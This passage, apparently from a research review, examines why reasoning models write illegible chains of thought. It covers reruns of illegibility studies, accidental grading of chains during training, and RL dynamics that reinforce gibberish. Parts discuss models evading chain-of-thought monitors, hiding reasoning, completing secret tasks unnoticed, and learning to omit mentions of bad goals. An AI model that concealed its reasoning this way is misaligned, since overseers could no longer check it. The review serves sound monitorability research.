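Astra's success at following such instructions is new. In OpenAI's earlier tests of 13 models, none controlled its chain more than 15.4% of the time. In the Astra card, for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the rate was 1.7% for GPT-5.5, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra. In one task, Astra alternated capital and lower-case letters throughout its chain while solving a physics problem. A sample of tidy prose is weaker evidence of how a model writes by default if the model can easily change its style on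 request.

When a task required written reasoning, OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide that reasoning in unrelated text. This is some evidence against a hidden code in Astra's ordinary-looking prose, although it comes from tests in which OpenAI asked the model to evade monitoring.

The card's summary of Apollo's work on Astra covers deception and awareness of being tested, but does not report the share of non-Latin tokens, which was 0.55% for GPT-5.3-Codex. That higher rate could be the start of a trend or specific to one programming model.

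## How common is unreadable reasoning, and does the model use it?

Researchers mostly can't access OpenAI's raw chains of thought, so they measure unreadable text in models that show their full reasoning. Jose's study, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, examined how often such text appears and whether the model needs it. People have repeatedly cited the study in arguments about both questions, but in April 2026 a rerun of one part gave a very different result, and Jose largely accepted the criticism.

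### What Jose measured

Jose tested 14 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. He removed the multiple-choice options to make the questions harder. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero, Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3 235B, and six of Anthropic's Claude models. He classed DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models distilled from R1 as non-reasoning models, although distilled models also write long chains of thought.

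He split each chain into chunks of about 5,000 characters, usually five to ten per chain, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o score each chunk for illegibility. A score of 1 means ordinary prose, 3 means some of the text is condensed, and above 5 means the text is hard to monitor.

R1-Zero averaged 4.59, R1 4.30, QwQ 3.78 and the distilled models about 3.3. DeepSeek-V3 almost never wrote illegible text. The Claude models stayed readable throughout, but every other reasoning model sometimes became illegible. Chains of thought usually began clearly and became less readable later, and they were more often illegible on harder questions.

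Jose thinks reinforcement learning is the likely cause, because R1 and V3 share a base model and only R1 had the problem. Model size also did little to predict whether chains of thought became illegible. But the comparison with V3 is weaker than it looks, because V3 doesn't write long chains of thought and so rarely reaches the length at which R1's text deteriorated.

Chain length could also explain part of the link with difficulty. Harder questions tend to need longer chains, and the later parts of a chain score worse regardless of the question. Comparing chunks at the same position in the chains for easy and hard questions would separate the two effects.

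### R1 on a different server

Jose ran R1 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies that host models. These companies may run the same model with different software and settings, and a faulty setup can make the model produce random words.

In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2026) found that all of Jose's main R1 requests had gone to a host called Targon. nostalgebraist reran the experiment on another host, Novita, with the same code, questions and grader. Both runs covered 100 questions, with three responses to each.

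| | Targon (Jose's run) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Chains scoring 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Chains scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Only three of the Novita chains scored 5, and none scored higher. About 35% of Targon's scored 5 or more.

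The accuracy figures help to show that Targon was the host at fault. On the questions where its chains averaged 7 or more, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. Both hosts had the same questions, so difficulty can't explain the gap. If strange text were part of how R1 reasons well, Targon should have had better answers than Novita, because its chains contained more of it.

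As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both hosts stored the model's numbers at the same reduced precision, so a difference in precision probably isn't the cause either. A run on DeepSeek's own servers would settle this, but DeepSeek no longer offers R1 there.

Jose called the rerun "pretty convincing" and conceded that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He had chosen hosts using OpenRouter's labels and says he should have tested how capable the model was on each one. He thinks the Qwen results depend less on the host, but isn't confident.

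The rerun didn't cover R1-Zero, so its score of 4.59 deserves little weight until someone repeats that test too. The distilled models' scores also look doubtful, since R1 itself scored well below them on Novita. It's still unclear why R1 on Targon wrote readable answers after its garbled chains, since a server fault should be able to garble answers as well.

The grader is a separate problem. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) also describes difficulty reproducing illegible reasoning in open models, and questions using a language model as the judge. Its author is the reader who had warned that graders disagree and may mark down coherent Chinese. Jose has since heard that his grader also inflated scores for reasoning that was readable but hard to follow. These errors make a moderate average such as QwQ's 3.78 hard to interpret. They don't explain the gap between Targon and Novita,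 because GPT-4o graded both.

nostalgebraist has read chains from many model families, including Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, and considers o3 the outlier and the rest much closer to ordinary English. This is one reader's judgement, but the rerun supports it for R1. Unreadable text seems rare in R1 when the host runs it properly, but QwQ's rate remains uncertain.

Reinforcement learning can still produce such text under some conditions. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* (2026) describes models distilled from R1 and then trained further on mathematics, with different sampling temperatures, KL settings and length limits. In several runs, especially those at high temperatures, the models reached high accuracy while writing nonsensical tokens. A high temperature makes improbable tokens more common, so these runs are weaker evidence about training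 at normal settings.

### Cutting QwQ's chains short

To find out whether QwQ was using its illegible text, Jose removed it:

1. He took a chain QwQ had written and found the first chunk with an illegibility score of 6 or more.
2. He deleted that chunk and everything after it.
3. He gave QwQ the remaining text as the start of its own reasoning and asked for an answer immediately.

Incorrect answers rose by 36%. Jose's post doesn't give the baseline or specify whether the increase is relative. If it is, a model that previously got 40 of 100 answers wrong would now get about 54 wrong. Jose concluded that the illegible portions were useful to the model, since cutting them should have had little effect if all the useful reasoning came earlier.

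But the cut also removes any readable reasoning that comes later. A chain might contain a few lines of nonsense and then work out the answer in clear English, and the test would delete both. Jose repeated the test with chunks of 500 characters and got similar results. Smaller chunks locate the start of the unreadable text more precisely, but the test still deletes everything after it.

QwQ also had to answer with its reasoning broken off partway, and being in that unfamiliar position can itself lower accuracy. Caleb Biddulph, replying to Jose, described a model that judged loan applications. Its accuracy fell from 99.5% to 81.3% when it had to answer immediately. He thinks its reasoning had contributed nothing of substance and the change simply confused the model. Jose chose not to let QwQ continue reasoning after the cut because it often wrote at least as much again.

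A control would help with both objections. Jose could cut fully readable chains at the same depth and measure how much accuracy falls. If accuracy fell just as much, the original test would show only that the later part of a chain matters, readable or not.

Other readers proposed deleting only the nonsensical words, then fine-tuning the model on the edited chains, paired with its original answers, so that it could get used to the missing words. One commenter was 90% confident that this would lower performance by no more than 3%. Biddulph suggested replacing the words with dots instead, in case the model used the words only for extra computation.

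Jose expected a larger fall in accuracy for chains as strange as o3's, because it is hard to tell which words in them matter. When he asked a Claude model to explain one such passage, it replied only that it was confused. He considered a fine-tuning experiment but did not run it, so the fall in accuracy remains weak evidence that QwQ used the unreadable words.

### A hundred attempts at each question

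In his other test, Jose sampled 100 responses from QwQ to each of 100 questions and calculated, for each question, the correlation between the legibility of the chain and whether the answer was correct. Comparing responses to the same question controls for difficulty, since hard questions produce both stranger text and more mistakes.

The average correlation between legibility and correctness was 0.061. That accounts for about 0.4% of the variation in correctness (0.061 squared), so legibility barely predicts whether an answer is right. The correlation was positive for some questions and negative for others. With 100 samples, chance alone will often produce correlations of 0.1 or more in either direction, so these differences don't by themselves show that strange text helps on some questions.

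Jose concludes that illegible reasoning isn't generally more effective than ordinary language. This is a reasonable reading, and it counts against the idea that QwQ had developed a private code that worked better. But if GPT-4o, the grader, marks some clear chains as illegible, a real relationship between legibility and accuracy will look weaker than it is.

A follow-up to *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, described in the replies to Jose's post, gave QwQ complete chains of its own reasoning, sampled several answers from each, and compared their accuracy with QwQ's usual accuracy on the question. Chains with higher illegibility scores led to more correct answers, but this advantage disappeared after adjusting for the length of the reasoning.

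The results of Jose's two tests can both be correct, because the tests compare illegible reasoning with different things. Cutting the chain compares it with no further reasoning, while the repeated samples compare it with readable reasoning. A model could benefit from illegible reasoning and do equally well with readable reasoning. Jose points out that this would still matter for safety, since a monitor can't check reasoning it can't follow.

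### Why are Claude's chains readable?

Jose takes the Claude models as evidence that strong performance doesn't require strange text and that training a model to write legibly shouldn't hurt its performance much. He also suggests that they may have had less reinforcement learning for long reasoning, since a chain of thought improves their scores less than other models'. The Claude models' reasoning may also look more legible than it is, because Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 returned a summary instead of the raw text for about 5% of chains. These were the especially long ones, and other models' text got worse in long chains.

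Schoen, the researcher on the o3 study, explains Claude's readability differently. He suspects that training has shaped the chains of thought of every Claude model, directly or through earlier models, so none of them shows the effect of rewarding correct answers alone. He thinks the meanings of words drift somewhat unless a developer acts to prevent it.

nostalgebraist objects that this view is hard to test. If strange chains count as evidence of drift, and readable chains count as evidence of hidden training pressure, then no model's chains could count against it. On nostalgebraist's account, capability training leaves the style of the chain fairly open, and the result depends on the model's starting point and the details of the training.

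In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic states that it doesn't train against monitors that read the chain of thought, with two exceptions. Filters with access to the chains selected some of the fine-tuning data, and a technical error let the code that calculates rewards see the chains in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes were tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, office tasks, and a small group of science and engineering tasks.

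*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) collects other such cases from Anthropic's reports, and readers added later models in the comments. According to a news item on Webull, an investment platform, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the figure for two newer models at 2.7% or more.

| Claude model | Exposure of the chain to reward or grading |
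|---|---|
| Opus 4 | Yes, because of unclear priorities; no share given |
| Opus 4.6 | Same error as Mythos Preview, plus another in under 0.01% of samples |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Same error as Mythos Preview |
| Mythos Preview | About 8% of episodes |
| Opus 4.7 | 7.8% of episodes |
| Opus 4.8 | Much less than Opus 4.7 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | At least 2.7% of episodes |

Most of these errors can't explain Jose's result, because he tested the six Claude models in 2025, before Opus 4.6 and its successors came out. Exposure also doesn't necessarily put pressure on the wording, since a program that rewards the model for producing a correct file can receive the chain and ignore it. However, Anthropic reports that in some cases the chains went to models trained to predict people's preferences, which could well give higher rewards to clear or harmless-sounding text. Anthropic doesn't know whether the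 error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning.

A more plausible explanation is that Mythos Preview inherited a readable style from earlier Claude models, which could happen even if nobody rewarded readability in its own training. Anthropic fine-tuned it on those models' transcripts early in training. The earlier models had learned in the same way from still earlier ones, going back to some that had incentives to minimise harmful content in their reasoning.

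Inheritance alone may not explain Claude's style, though. DeepSeek-AI also began R1's training with carefully edited chains, and language mixing came back once reinforcement learning started. If Claude's style survived much more training than R1 had, something else probably helped preserve it.

The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests one possibility in an appendix to the post on Anthropic's errors. He thinks Claude doesn't strongly separate its thinking from its output and sometimes thinks in the output. Training the output to please users would then affect the chain of thought too. He thinks this influences the chain more than the accidental exposure does. Anthropic describes a similar route, noting that Mythos Preview occasionally writes text like its private reasoning in messages to the user.

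Greenblatt believes that Claude's chains of thought reveal significantly less of the model's reasoning than OpenAI's do, largely because of this indirect pressure. If he's right, Claude's readable prose could be less informative than o3's strange prose.

Opus 4.8 had much less exposure than Opus 4.7, yet Anthropic found no significant change in its ability to complete a secret task unnoticed or in how well a monitor could follow its reasoning. This suggests that direct exposure had little effect on either, but the comparison isn't conclusive because Opus 4.8 may have inherited its habits from models with more exposure.

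OpenAI has also accidentally graded chains of thought during training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that a grader with access to the chain affected 1.5% of training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The review describes how even a small amount of such grading could do unnoticed harm. If the grader penalised only the rare chains that mentioned a bad goal, the model could learn to omit such mentions while its average monitorability score stayed the same. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they considered this unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

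Claude therefore shows that a highly capable model can write readable chains. It doesn't show whether they would stay readable or drift without pressure toward readability, because Anthropic's account includes several sources of that pressure. To find out, a developer could train two copies of one model on the same tasks, starting one from inherited transcripts and the other from a base model, and hide both chains from every grader.

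### Measures that don't depend on one grader

Paraphrasing can test for hidden content without asking a model to rate the text. If a chain carries information in its exact choice of words, rewriting it in different words should destroy that information and lower accuracy. In a test that included fine-tuning, paraphrasing Mythos Preview's reasoning didn't hurt its performance on mathematics problems. Anthropic, which ran the test, concludes that the model doesn't use its reasoning text in ways people can't read, at least in mathematics.

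The paraphrase test would miss any benefit that unreadable text might give a model just by adding tokens. Each extra token gives the model another round of computation even if the token means nothing, so a paraphrase of similar length would preserve the benefit. Anthropic believes that Mythos Preview can get a limited benefit from filler, such as a repeated "1 2 3" in place of its reasoning. It considers such computation much weaker than ordinary written reasoning because the model can't build one step on another from token to token.

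Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, use a weaker model as the reader. They collected 84,396 chains from 12 open models on mathematics, science and law school admission questions. They then gave a small model the first part of a chain, asked it to finish the problem, and repeated this with longer and longer parts. Their main measure, transfer utility, is the small model's average accuracy over all these lengths:

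transfer utility = sum of accuracies at each length / number of lengths

Suppose the small model solves 20% of problems after seeing a quarter of each chain, 40% after half, 60% after three quarters and 80% after the whole chain. If those were the only four lengths tested, the transfer utility would be 50%. The researchers used steps of 2% and two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B. The table shows some of their results.

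| Model | Accuracy on the tasks | Rank for transfer utility (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
| Magistral Small | 62% | 12 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 |

R1 and QwQ had poor legibility scores in Jose's study but rank near the top in Roytburg and colleagues' study. A small model could hardly make such good use of their chains if much of the text were gibberish. But Roytburg and colleagues kept only problems that all the large models had solved, which leaves out the hardest questions, where Jose found the most illegible text.

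The measure also gives better scores to chains that spell everything out. R1 and QwQ write at length and repeat themselves, while the GPT-OSS models are brief. Length doesn't fully explain the rankings, which stayed fairly similar after the researchers adjusted for it (a correlation of 0.73). The rankings also changed little when the researchers used a different small model or removed the parts of chains that already contained the answer.

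In Roytburg and colleagues' results, more accurate models tend to rank lower for transfer utility, but the correlation is modest (−0.39) and Kimi K2 Thinking is a clear exception. Their statement that the most accurate models rank lowest is therefore too strong. A low rank doesn't mean strange prose, because GPT-OSS-120B could write clear sentences and still skip steps that a small model needs.

Neither method identifies which parts of a chain the model used. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) estimates this for each step by having the model continue the chain many times and comparing the average reward with and without that step. If 40 of 100 continuations are correct without the step and 55 of 100 are correct with it, the step's estimated effect is 0.15. When other models judged from the text which steps were important, the capable ones did only slightly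 better than a simple baseline.

This makes it hard to tell by reading whether strange text matters. Applying the same method to QwQ's illegible passages would answer Jose's question more directly than cutting off the rest of the chain, because the model could keep reasoning after each passage.

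## Why would reward for correct answers produce strange text?

In the earlier group of 16 answers, 8 of which were correct, a useless word could get a net push of +2 by appearing in five correct answers and three wrong ones. In the next group, it could just as easily get −2.

Suppose the word appears in a random 8 of the 16 answers in each group. Its net push then averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 2.1. The pushes add up as a random walk, so the typical distance of their total from zero grows with the square root of the number of groups. That distance would be about 21 after 100 groups and about 210 after 10,000.

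The total for a word that regularly accompanies success grows much faster. At +2 per group, it reaches +200 after 100 groups and +20,000 after 10,000, even though the word doesn't improve the answer. This could happen, 1a3orn suggests, when a model reasons well, accidentally repeats a word, and then gets the answer right. The update reinforces the repetition along with the reasoning, so similar reasoning is more likely to lead to the same repetition next time. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins important games in red socks and keeps wearing them.

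The growth eventually stops because the advantages in a group add up to zero. Once all 16 answers contain the word equally often, their effects on its probability cancel out. But the reward won't remove the word unless some answers leave it out and score higher.

Hard questions make the process more erratic. When only one answer in 16 is correct, a stray word in that answer gets a push 15 times as strong as one in a wrong answer does. The average push on a word unrelated to success is still zero, but one correct answer containing it can outweigh many wrong ones.

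### Rare tokens and unstable training

The same advantage also affects rare tokens more than common ones. When the model samples a token with probability p, the update changes that token's raw score in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.01 for a token with a 99% chance of appearing and 0.99 for one with a 1% chance.

*STAPO* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) traces unstable training to about 0.01% of tokens, which it calls spurious. These tokens contribute little to a correct answer but get its full reward, which makes their updates abnormally large. When the researchers skipped those updates in training Qwen models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, training became steadier and scores on six mathematics benchmarks improved by an average of 7.13% over other methods. *When Implausible Tokens Get Reinforced* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also addresses the problem that methods like GRPO give every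 token the same advantage.

Training can become further destabilized when developers sample answers with one program and calculate the updates with another, as they often do, because the two programs may assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. One correction, importance sampling, multiplies each update by the ratio of the two probabilities. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) reports that training is steadier with this correction and with clipping, which limits how far one update can move a probability. Its conclusions are about stability and performance, so a link between the mismatch and strange prose is plausible but unproven.

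Other results suggest that ordinary training rarely favours improbable tokens. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning changed the chosen token at only 1–3% of positions, and that the new token was always among the base model's five most likely. According to *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), standard GRPO suppresses useful but improbable words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which can open a new line of reasoning. Raising randomness for all tokens made irrelevant words such as "cost" and "fine" more common.

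### Vestigial text

Caleb Biddulph argues in *Vestigial reasoning in RL* that chains of thought also contain "vestigial" reasoning, which was associated with high reward during training but no longer serves a purpose. His main example is the loan model mentioned earlier, which Andy Arditi and colleagues rewarded for following a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadian applicants.

Early in training, a chain that mentions an applicant's nationality is more likely to end in the right decision, so the update reinforces such chains. Meanwhile, the model may learn to apply the rule directly when it writes its decision. After that, mentioning nationality neither raises nor lowers the reward, so the reward doesn't train the model to stop doing it.

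When the trained model had to answer without a chain of thought, its accuracy fell from 99.5% to 81.3%, or to 73.6% if the prompt still asked for reasoning. Biddulph attributes the drop to confusion. However, if half the applications deserved approval, guessing would score 50%, and 81.3% is only about 63% of the way from 50% to 99.5%. The chain of thought may therefore still have helped the model answer correctly.

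Arditi and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing opposite rules. The model should approve applicants with a positive net income under one rule and those with a negative net income under the other. When the model mentions income in its chain of thought, it usually treats a high income as a good sign, which leads to the right decision under the first rule and the wrong one under the second. Across the rules they tried, training tended to make the model mention the deciding attribute more often if using it was initially associated with correct answers, and less often if it was associated with wrong ones.

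This shows that the reward can make a model write more of whatever happens to accompany success. The loan chains were in ordinary English, though, so they support Biddulph's account of strange text only by analogy. The task was also simple enough for the model to solve without writing anything, which isn't true of hard mathematics.

A commenter expects a length penalty to remove most useless text. Biddulph agrees it probably would, but he advises against one because it might teach the model to hide more reasoning in fewer tokens.

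### Training small models to write nonsense

The high-temperature runs mentioned earlier come from *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, which trained R1 distillations with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on math problems.

At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 1.5, a token that was 1,000 times less likely than the top candidate becomes only 100 times less likely. A vocabulary can contain more than 100,000 tokens, so the combined chance of picking an unlikely one can be considerable.

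On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, several training runs at temperature 1.5 produced more and more nonsense while accuracy stayed level or rose. These runs also had an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for spreading probability over many tokens. Removing the bonus or lowering the temperature to 1.3 left little or no nonsense.

In one chain, the 1.5B model works out how many weeks of babysitting will pay for a phone. Programming terms and scraps of Thai and Korean break up the sentences, and one interruption splits the word "babysitting". The full calculation is still readable: $800 − $240 = $560, and $560 / $80 = 7 weeks. The researchers found the same pattern in their other examples and concluded that the models had learned to ignore the nonsense. They suggest testing this by training a model on chains with the nonsense removed, but they didn't do so themselves.

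Some strange tokens, including "Schedulers", "Illuminate" and 并不意味 ("does not mean"), recurred in runs with different random seeds. A pure random walk would tend to favour different tokens each time, so something probably made these easier to reinforce. The starting model may already have given them relatively high probabilities, which the researchers propose checking.

Training on about 64,000 problems from a larger collection, Big-Math, produced nonsense at temperature 1.5 even without the entropy bonus. Some of the nonsense remained when the researchers sampled from the trained model at temperature 1. They can't explain why the bonus seemed necessary on GSM8K but not on Big-Math.

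Another experiment used a negative KL coefficient, which rewards the model for moving away from its reference model. The model often solved the problem in clear English and then added hundreds of tokens of repeated punctuation. This was an easy way to earn the extra reward, since text after the solution can't spoil it. At a low sampling temperature of 0.3, models often stayed readable despite the same pressure, perhaps because they rarely sampled anything strange enough to reinforce.

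### Length limits

A limit on length might be expected to produce a compressed private language. To test this, the researchers gave the 7B model a target length and used this reward:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.002 × |target length − actual length|

Missing the target by 500 tokens therefore reduces the reward as much as a wrong answer does. After training on 8,000 examples with targets of 10 and 500 tokens, the model still used about 270 tokens when the target was 10. It got 86.5% of those problems right, compared with 88.8% when the target was 500.

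A longer run with a target of 50 tokens for every problem mostly eliminated useful reasoning. On a problem about how far one runner beats another, the model wrote "The result is 14 meters" twice, apparently to fill the space. The correct answer is 56 meters. When the researchers lowered the target gradually instead, responses shrank to about 180 tokens and accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%, but the text stayed mostly legible. They found no good example of reasoning that was compressed, unreadable and still useful.

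Making a model write more than it otherwise would may be riskier for legibility. A commenter who trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to forecast events saw its chains of thought getting shorter, so they added a penalty for straying too far from a target length. A target of about 600 tokens gave normal text, about 1,000 gave strange text and about 1,600 gave complete gibberish. The commenter suspects the model was filling space with harmless nonsense. This is only an anecdote, because the tolerance around the target also varied and the commenter deleted the logs.

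These experiments show that a model can earn reward while writing nonsense, but they do little to explain why o3 writes "marinade". High temperatures garbled the final answers as well as the chains, whereas in the puzzling cases, larger models write a strange chain and then a clean answer. The small models also had fairly easy problems and short training runs, so they had little need or time to learn to use the nonsense. A larger model might be better at ignoring strange tokens or at learning to reason with them.

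### Gibberish in software tasks

Meta saw gibberish get reinforced in a larger model, Code World Model, which it trained to write and repair software. *CWM* (2025) reports that gibberish usually lowers the reward and becomes rarer early in reinforcement learning. It can become more common later, because some responses that contain it succeed and training reinforces them. Meta saw this especially in tasks where the model runs commands and edits files over as many as 128 turns to fix a software problem.

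A long attempt can contain a stretch of nonsense and still earn the full reward of 1, because the repair only has to pass the hidden tests. Meta had also dropped the KL penalty, which might have kept the wording closer to the earlier model's.

Meta's solution was to discard any attempt containing a token that met two conditions:

1. Its number in the vocabulary was above 100,000. The vocabulary has 128,256 tokens in roughly descending order of frequency, so high numbers mean rare tokens.
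2. Its log probability was below −log(128,256) − 2, which means a probability of about one in a million. Picking a token from the vocabulary completely at random would give each one a probability about seven times higher.

Meta says that discarding attempts containing gibberish stopped the gibberish from increasing. A discarded attempt has no effect on the update, so training neither rewards its correct answer nor penalizes its gibberish.

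The filter probably wouldn't catch o3's odd vocabulary. A token passes if it is fairly common in general or if training has already made it likely in that context. "Disclaim" would pass once training had made it likely, and an ordinary word with a private meaning would pass because it is common. *CWM* confirms that reward can spread gibberish in a realistic setting, but it doesn't report how common the gibberish was or test whether it helped the model.

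### Six explanations

1a3orn describes six possible causes of strange text and gives predictions for each that help distinguish it from the others. The causes can operate together.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| More efficient language | Removing the strange words greatly reduces accuracy |
| Accidental by-product | Removing them has little or no effect |
| Clearing the context | Strange text comes in large blocks, and models with tools write less of it |
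| Concealment | Strange text increases when a person is likely to be checking |
| Undirected drift | Penalising strange text doesn't reduce accuracy |
| Conflicting habits | Strange text appears mainly on unusual questions and doesn't increase much during training |

Token counts give the least support to the idea that the strange text is a more efficient language. In *the unintelligibility is ours*, 1a3orn examines DeepSeek-V3.2, which was trained with a length penalty and often shortens words late in its chains. On puzzles about animals, it wrote "Dg" for "Dog" and "Fs" for "Fish", though each abbreviation takes two tokens and each full word takes one. One passage of shorthand took 92 tokens, and restoring the full words reduced it to 89. This is a single passage, and a language could also be efficient by expressing ideas more precisely. Jose found that QwQ did worse when he cut its chains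 at the first illegible part, which seems to favour the idea of a more efficient language, but his cut also removed readable reasoning.

1a3orn also expects a working language to follow the Zipf–Mandelbrot law, as human languages do. Under this law, a word's frequency falls predictably with its rank. This would be a weak test for most chains of thought, because a chain that is mostly ordinary English would roughly follow the law whether or not its few strange words meant anything.

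The idea that strange text is an accidental by-product best fits the small R1 distillations, where the readable text contained all the steps needed. Jose favours a variant in which strange tokens carry no reasoning but give the model extra rounds of computation, so removing them would lower accuracy slightly. By-products may also become useful later. 1a3orn suggests that meaningless text could start to help by clearing the context and eventually become part of the reasoning. A commenter on the small-model experiments expects something similar with enough training, because making some use of the existing text should earn more reward than ignoring it.

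Filler might help a model stop repeating a failed approach by clearing the context, since 100 or 1,000 tokens of it might weaken the influence of what the model has just written. The o3 loop that ends with "Let's step back" fits this explanation well. But Schoen attributes such loops mostly to safety training, so they may be weak evidence about the effects of rewarding correct answers. Meta's experience also goes against the prediction about tools, since gibberish increased most in tasks where the model had several tools. However, those attempts were very long, which gave gibberish more chances to appear.

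There is little evidence that models write strange text to conceal their reasoning. o3 used "marinade" more often when answering science questions than in tests of deception, and the small models wrote nonsense while solving school mathematics, where they had nothing to hide.

Random drift in how the model uses words is harder to rule out. 1a3orn thinks it can't be the whole explanation, because rewarding models for keeping to one language seems to reduce their performance somewhat. But that result is about language mixing, and it doesn't show whether making a model use "watchers" in its ordinary sense would also reduce performance. OpenAI found that the use of such words changed during o3's capabilities training, which would fit either random drift or a useful new shorthand.

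In a well-known case from 2017, before reasoning models, researchers at Facebook trained two programs to bargain over items such as books, hats and balls, with a reward that depended on the deal. When both programs kept learning, their messages drifted away from English and filled with repetitions such as "to me to me to me". To fix this, the researchers kept one program fixed after it had learned from human conversations, so the other had to write messages that an English-trained partner could handle. They also mixed in further training on human conversations.

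Only the model that writes a chain of thought has to make use of it, so no outside partner anchors its language. A KL penalty with a fixed reference model also anchors the language, but DeepSeek-AI kept updating its reference model during R1-Zero's training, and Meta and Mistral did not use the penalty.

Two habits that work well separately can interfere with each other, as when someone puts the milk in the cupboard and the cereal in the fridge. A model can show this confusion only in its text. Such confusion should be rarer on familiar kinds of question, where training has had time to resolve the conflict. But the small models wrote more nonsense as they trained on the same kind of problem, so conflicting habits are unlikely to explain it. A better test for larger models would combine two difficult subjects in one question and compare the chain of thought with the chains for each subject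 alone.

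## What mixed-language and informal text do models learn before reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning can only make a kind of text more common if the model already writes it at least occasionally. Models learn to write most of these kinds of text during pretraining, so the pretraining corpus affects which kinds reinforcement learning can make more common.

### How much of the corpus mixes languages

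Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, examined the training data of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They divided the data into pieces of up to 2,048 tokens and used a program to label the language of each token. A piece counted as bilingual if it had a continuous stretch of English and a continuous stretch of any of 44 other languages. About 1.4% of the pieces met this test.

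*The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar share, about 2%, in 240 billion tokens of web text in English, German, Spanish and French.

In *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found Chinese-English mixing in 0.4% of the documents in an English collection of educational web pages and 51.2% of those in a Chinese one.

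This imbalance may help explain why, in the tests by Li and colleagues, R1-Zero switched from Chinese into English but never from English into Chinese. A model trained on such pages would have seen English inside Chinese text far more often than the reverse. DeepSeek's corpus may have a different balance, though.

Even supposedly English corpora contain other languages. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, estimated that less than 1% of the text in six such corpora was not in English, but that this amounted to up to 406 million tokens in a single corpus. They doubt that anyone can train a truly monolingual model at scale. Repeating R1-Zero's training from a base model that knows only one language would therefore be difficult.

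### Translations, names and true alternation

Most bilingual documents look nothing like a chain of thought that changes language halfway through. Briakou and colleagues sorted 100 English-French pieces from PaLM's data by hand:

| Kind of text | Share |
|---|---|
| Unrelated text on the same page | 24% |
| Names or references in their original language | 21% |
| Translations | 20% |
| Related content that isn't a translation | 20% |
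| Speakers alternating between languages in a conversation | 10% |
| Detection errors | 5% |

If alternation made up 10% of the bilingual pieces in every language, it would appear in about one piece in 700 overall. PaLM's 780 billion tokens make up at least 380 million pieces, so its training data would still contain more than 500,000 examples. This is a rough estimate because it extrapolates from ten English-French examples to 44 languages.

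Shao and colleagues classified 72% of their bilingual documents as code-switching, but they included articles with foreign quotations or technical terms, which Briakou and colleagues would mostly have counted as references. Much of the code-switching in the English-French data came from Pinterest, forums and Amazon.

The study of Chinese and English distinguishes single words from whole sentences, and translations in brackets from text that appears in only one language. In the Chinese collection, about 73% of the mixed segments involved words within a sentence, often names such as "Microsoft" or terms such as "CAR-T", a cancer treatment. Only 2% were whole English sentences without a Chinese version beside them. (Another 24% were irrelevant, such as Japanese text or nonsense.)

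Using the English word "undefined" in a Chinese chain of thought therefore follows a very common pattern, while switching into English for a long stretch follows a rare one. R1-Zero seemed to make long switches, and R1 short ones.

The English collection does contain passages close to the long kind. In one, a Chinese sentence appears in the middle of a series of English exam questions about Chinese festivals and explains what the question is meant to test. A teacher presumably wrote it for students who read both languages. A model could learn from such pages that comments on a problem may be in a different language from the problem.

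*MC²* (2023), a corpus of minority languages in China, contains the same mixture of names and translations. Chinese characters appear in 3.3% of its documents. Switches within a sentence are often Chinese names or the titles of Chinese works, and neighbouring sentences in different languages are often translations of each other.

True alternation between languages is easier to find in casual writing. *CodeSwitch-Reddit* (2019) collected more than 135,000 Reddit posts that mix two languages. The posts average 75 tokens, so they total only about 10 million, though the collection covers just one site and five language pairs.

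It's unclear how much a model needs bilingual documents to learn to mix languages. Shao and colleagues trained small models from scratch with and without them. Removing the documents cut the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8 but changed results on understanding and reasoning tasks by at most 4%. Putting back only the code-switched documents raised the translation score to 12.4, while putting back only the parallel translations raised it to 20.2.

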